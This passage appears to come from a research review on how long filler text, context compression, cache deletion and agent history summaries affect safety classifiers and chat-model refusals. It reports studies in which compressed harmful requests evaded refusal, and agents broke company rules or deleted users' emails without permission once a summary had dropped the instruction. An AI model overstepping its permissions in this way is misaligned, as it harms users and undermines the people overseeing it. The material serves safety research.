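The short and long prompts contained different requests, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the large ones show that performance depends heavily on the classifier's design. The averaging probe dilutes short harmful requests in long text because 100 harmful tokens among 900,000 contribute only about 0.01% of the average. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but one such probe flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. The probe with 10-token windows missed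 few harmful requests and flagged only 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

Training on long prompts also worked, although it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did well without special training for the task. A classifier can therefore work despite nearly a million tokens of filler, even when the filler is on-topic.

### When shorter input lowers refusals

Nguyen and Lin (2026) found in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* that compressing the context can greatly reduce refusals, so a shorter context is not always safer. They used encoders, which convert a text into a smaller set of learned vectors, and had four older chat models answer from the vectors alone. The table shows the percentage of 156 harmful requests that each model refused.

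| Model | Ordinary text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97.4 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 36.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 62.8 | 10.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 9.0 |

The encoders compressed the harmful request itself. The prompts had no filler, so the experiment does not show that removing filler makes a model less safe. Companies more often compress a long document and leave the user's question as text, a setup Nguyen and Lin did not test.

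The encoders had learned to preserve a text's meaning, but they were not trained to preserve whatever triggers a refusal. In the two models the researchers examined, compressed requests no longer activated the refusal direction. Adding a correction to the vectors brought refusals back, so the models could still refuse. On AdvBench, the correction raised Mistral 7B v0.2's refusal rate from 20.4% to as much as 81.2%, above the 62.7% it reached with ordinary text.

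A different form of compression had much less effect. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache, and software can delete some of them to save memory. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, 2026) placed 2,048 tokens of neutral filler before 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5 3B, then deleted about 70% of the cache. Refusals fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when counted with a list of phrases, but barely changed when counted with a classifier, from 99.0% to 99.5%. The list had missed refusals that used other wording. A human checked 56 answers on which the two methods differed and agreed with the classifier on 53.

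On another set of 200 requests, the classifier's figure did fall from 97.0% to 92.5%, so deleting the cache may sometimes weaken refusals slightly. Nguyen and Lin used a language model as their judge, so a crude phrase list can't explain their much larger drops.

An agent's summary of its history can also leave out a safety rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After a summary replaced the history, they broke rules in 30% of trials. In another test, GLM-5.1 never broke the rule with a full history of 5,900 tokens, but broke it 60% of the time when a shorter summary omitted the rule. Restoring the rule to the summary brought violations back to zero.

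Summaries had much less effect on behaviour that models learn in training. Violations rose by 50 points for company rules but by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing private data. A summary is therefore more likely to erase a local instruction than a trained refusal, but losing that instruction can still cause damage. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before the summary and in 30 afterwards.

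### From classifiers to chat models

The classifiers' decline does not translate directly into missed refusals by chat models. A classifier judges a whole text and approves it if it overlooks the unsafe passage, whereas a chat model has to notice a harmful request before it can help with it. Filler therefore causes harmful compliance only if the model notices the request and still fails to treat it as harmful.

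This may help explain why chat models did so much better in Fu and colleagues' experiment with book text, though the comparison is loose because those models were mostly larger and the requests were blunter. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also provide a small test of filler in a chat model. Before they deleted any of the cache, Qwen2.5 3B refused 97.0% of harmful requests with no filler, 96.5% with 512 tokens and 98.0% with 2,048. These figures are based on the phrase list, and 2,048 tokens is short, but they show no sign of the early decline found in many classifiers.

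Chat models and safety classifiers may also respond to filler in similar ways. Chen and colleagues compared the six classifiers with the general models they were built from. Largely the same attention heads focused on unsafe passages in both, and the classifier training had mainly strengthened them. A chat model may therefore depend on similar heads to notice a harmful request, and filler could dilute their attention too. Nobody has tested whether strengthening these heads in a chat model increases refusals under long filler.

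In a product that uses both a chat model and a safety classifier, the effect of filler depends on what the classifier reads. A classifier that checks the whole prompt must find the phone question in the drainage report. If it checks only the question and the chat model's answer, the filler can affect it only by changing the answer. When She and colleagues showed classifiers the same answers with and without the retrieved documents, 8.4% of the verdicts changed. People checked a sample of 150 changes and found that 64% were for the worse. Leaving the documents out would prevent these changes, though a classifier sometimes needs a document to understand what an answer means.
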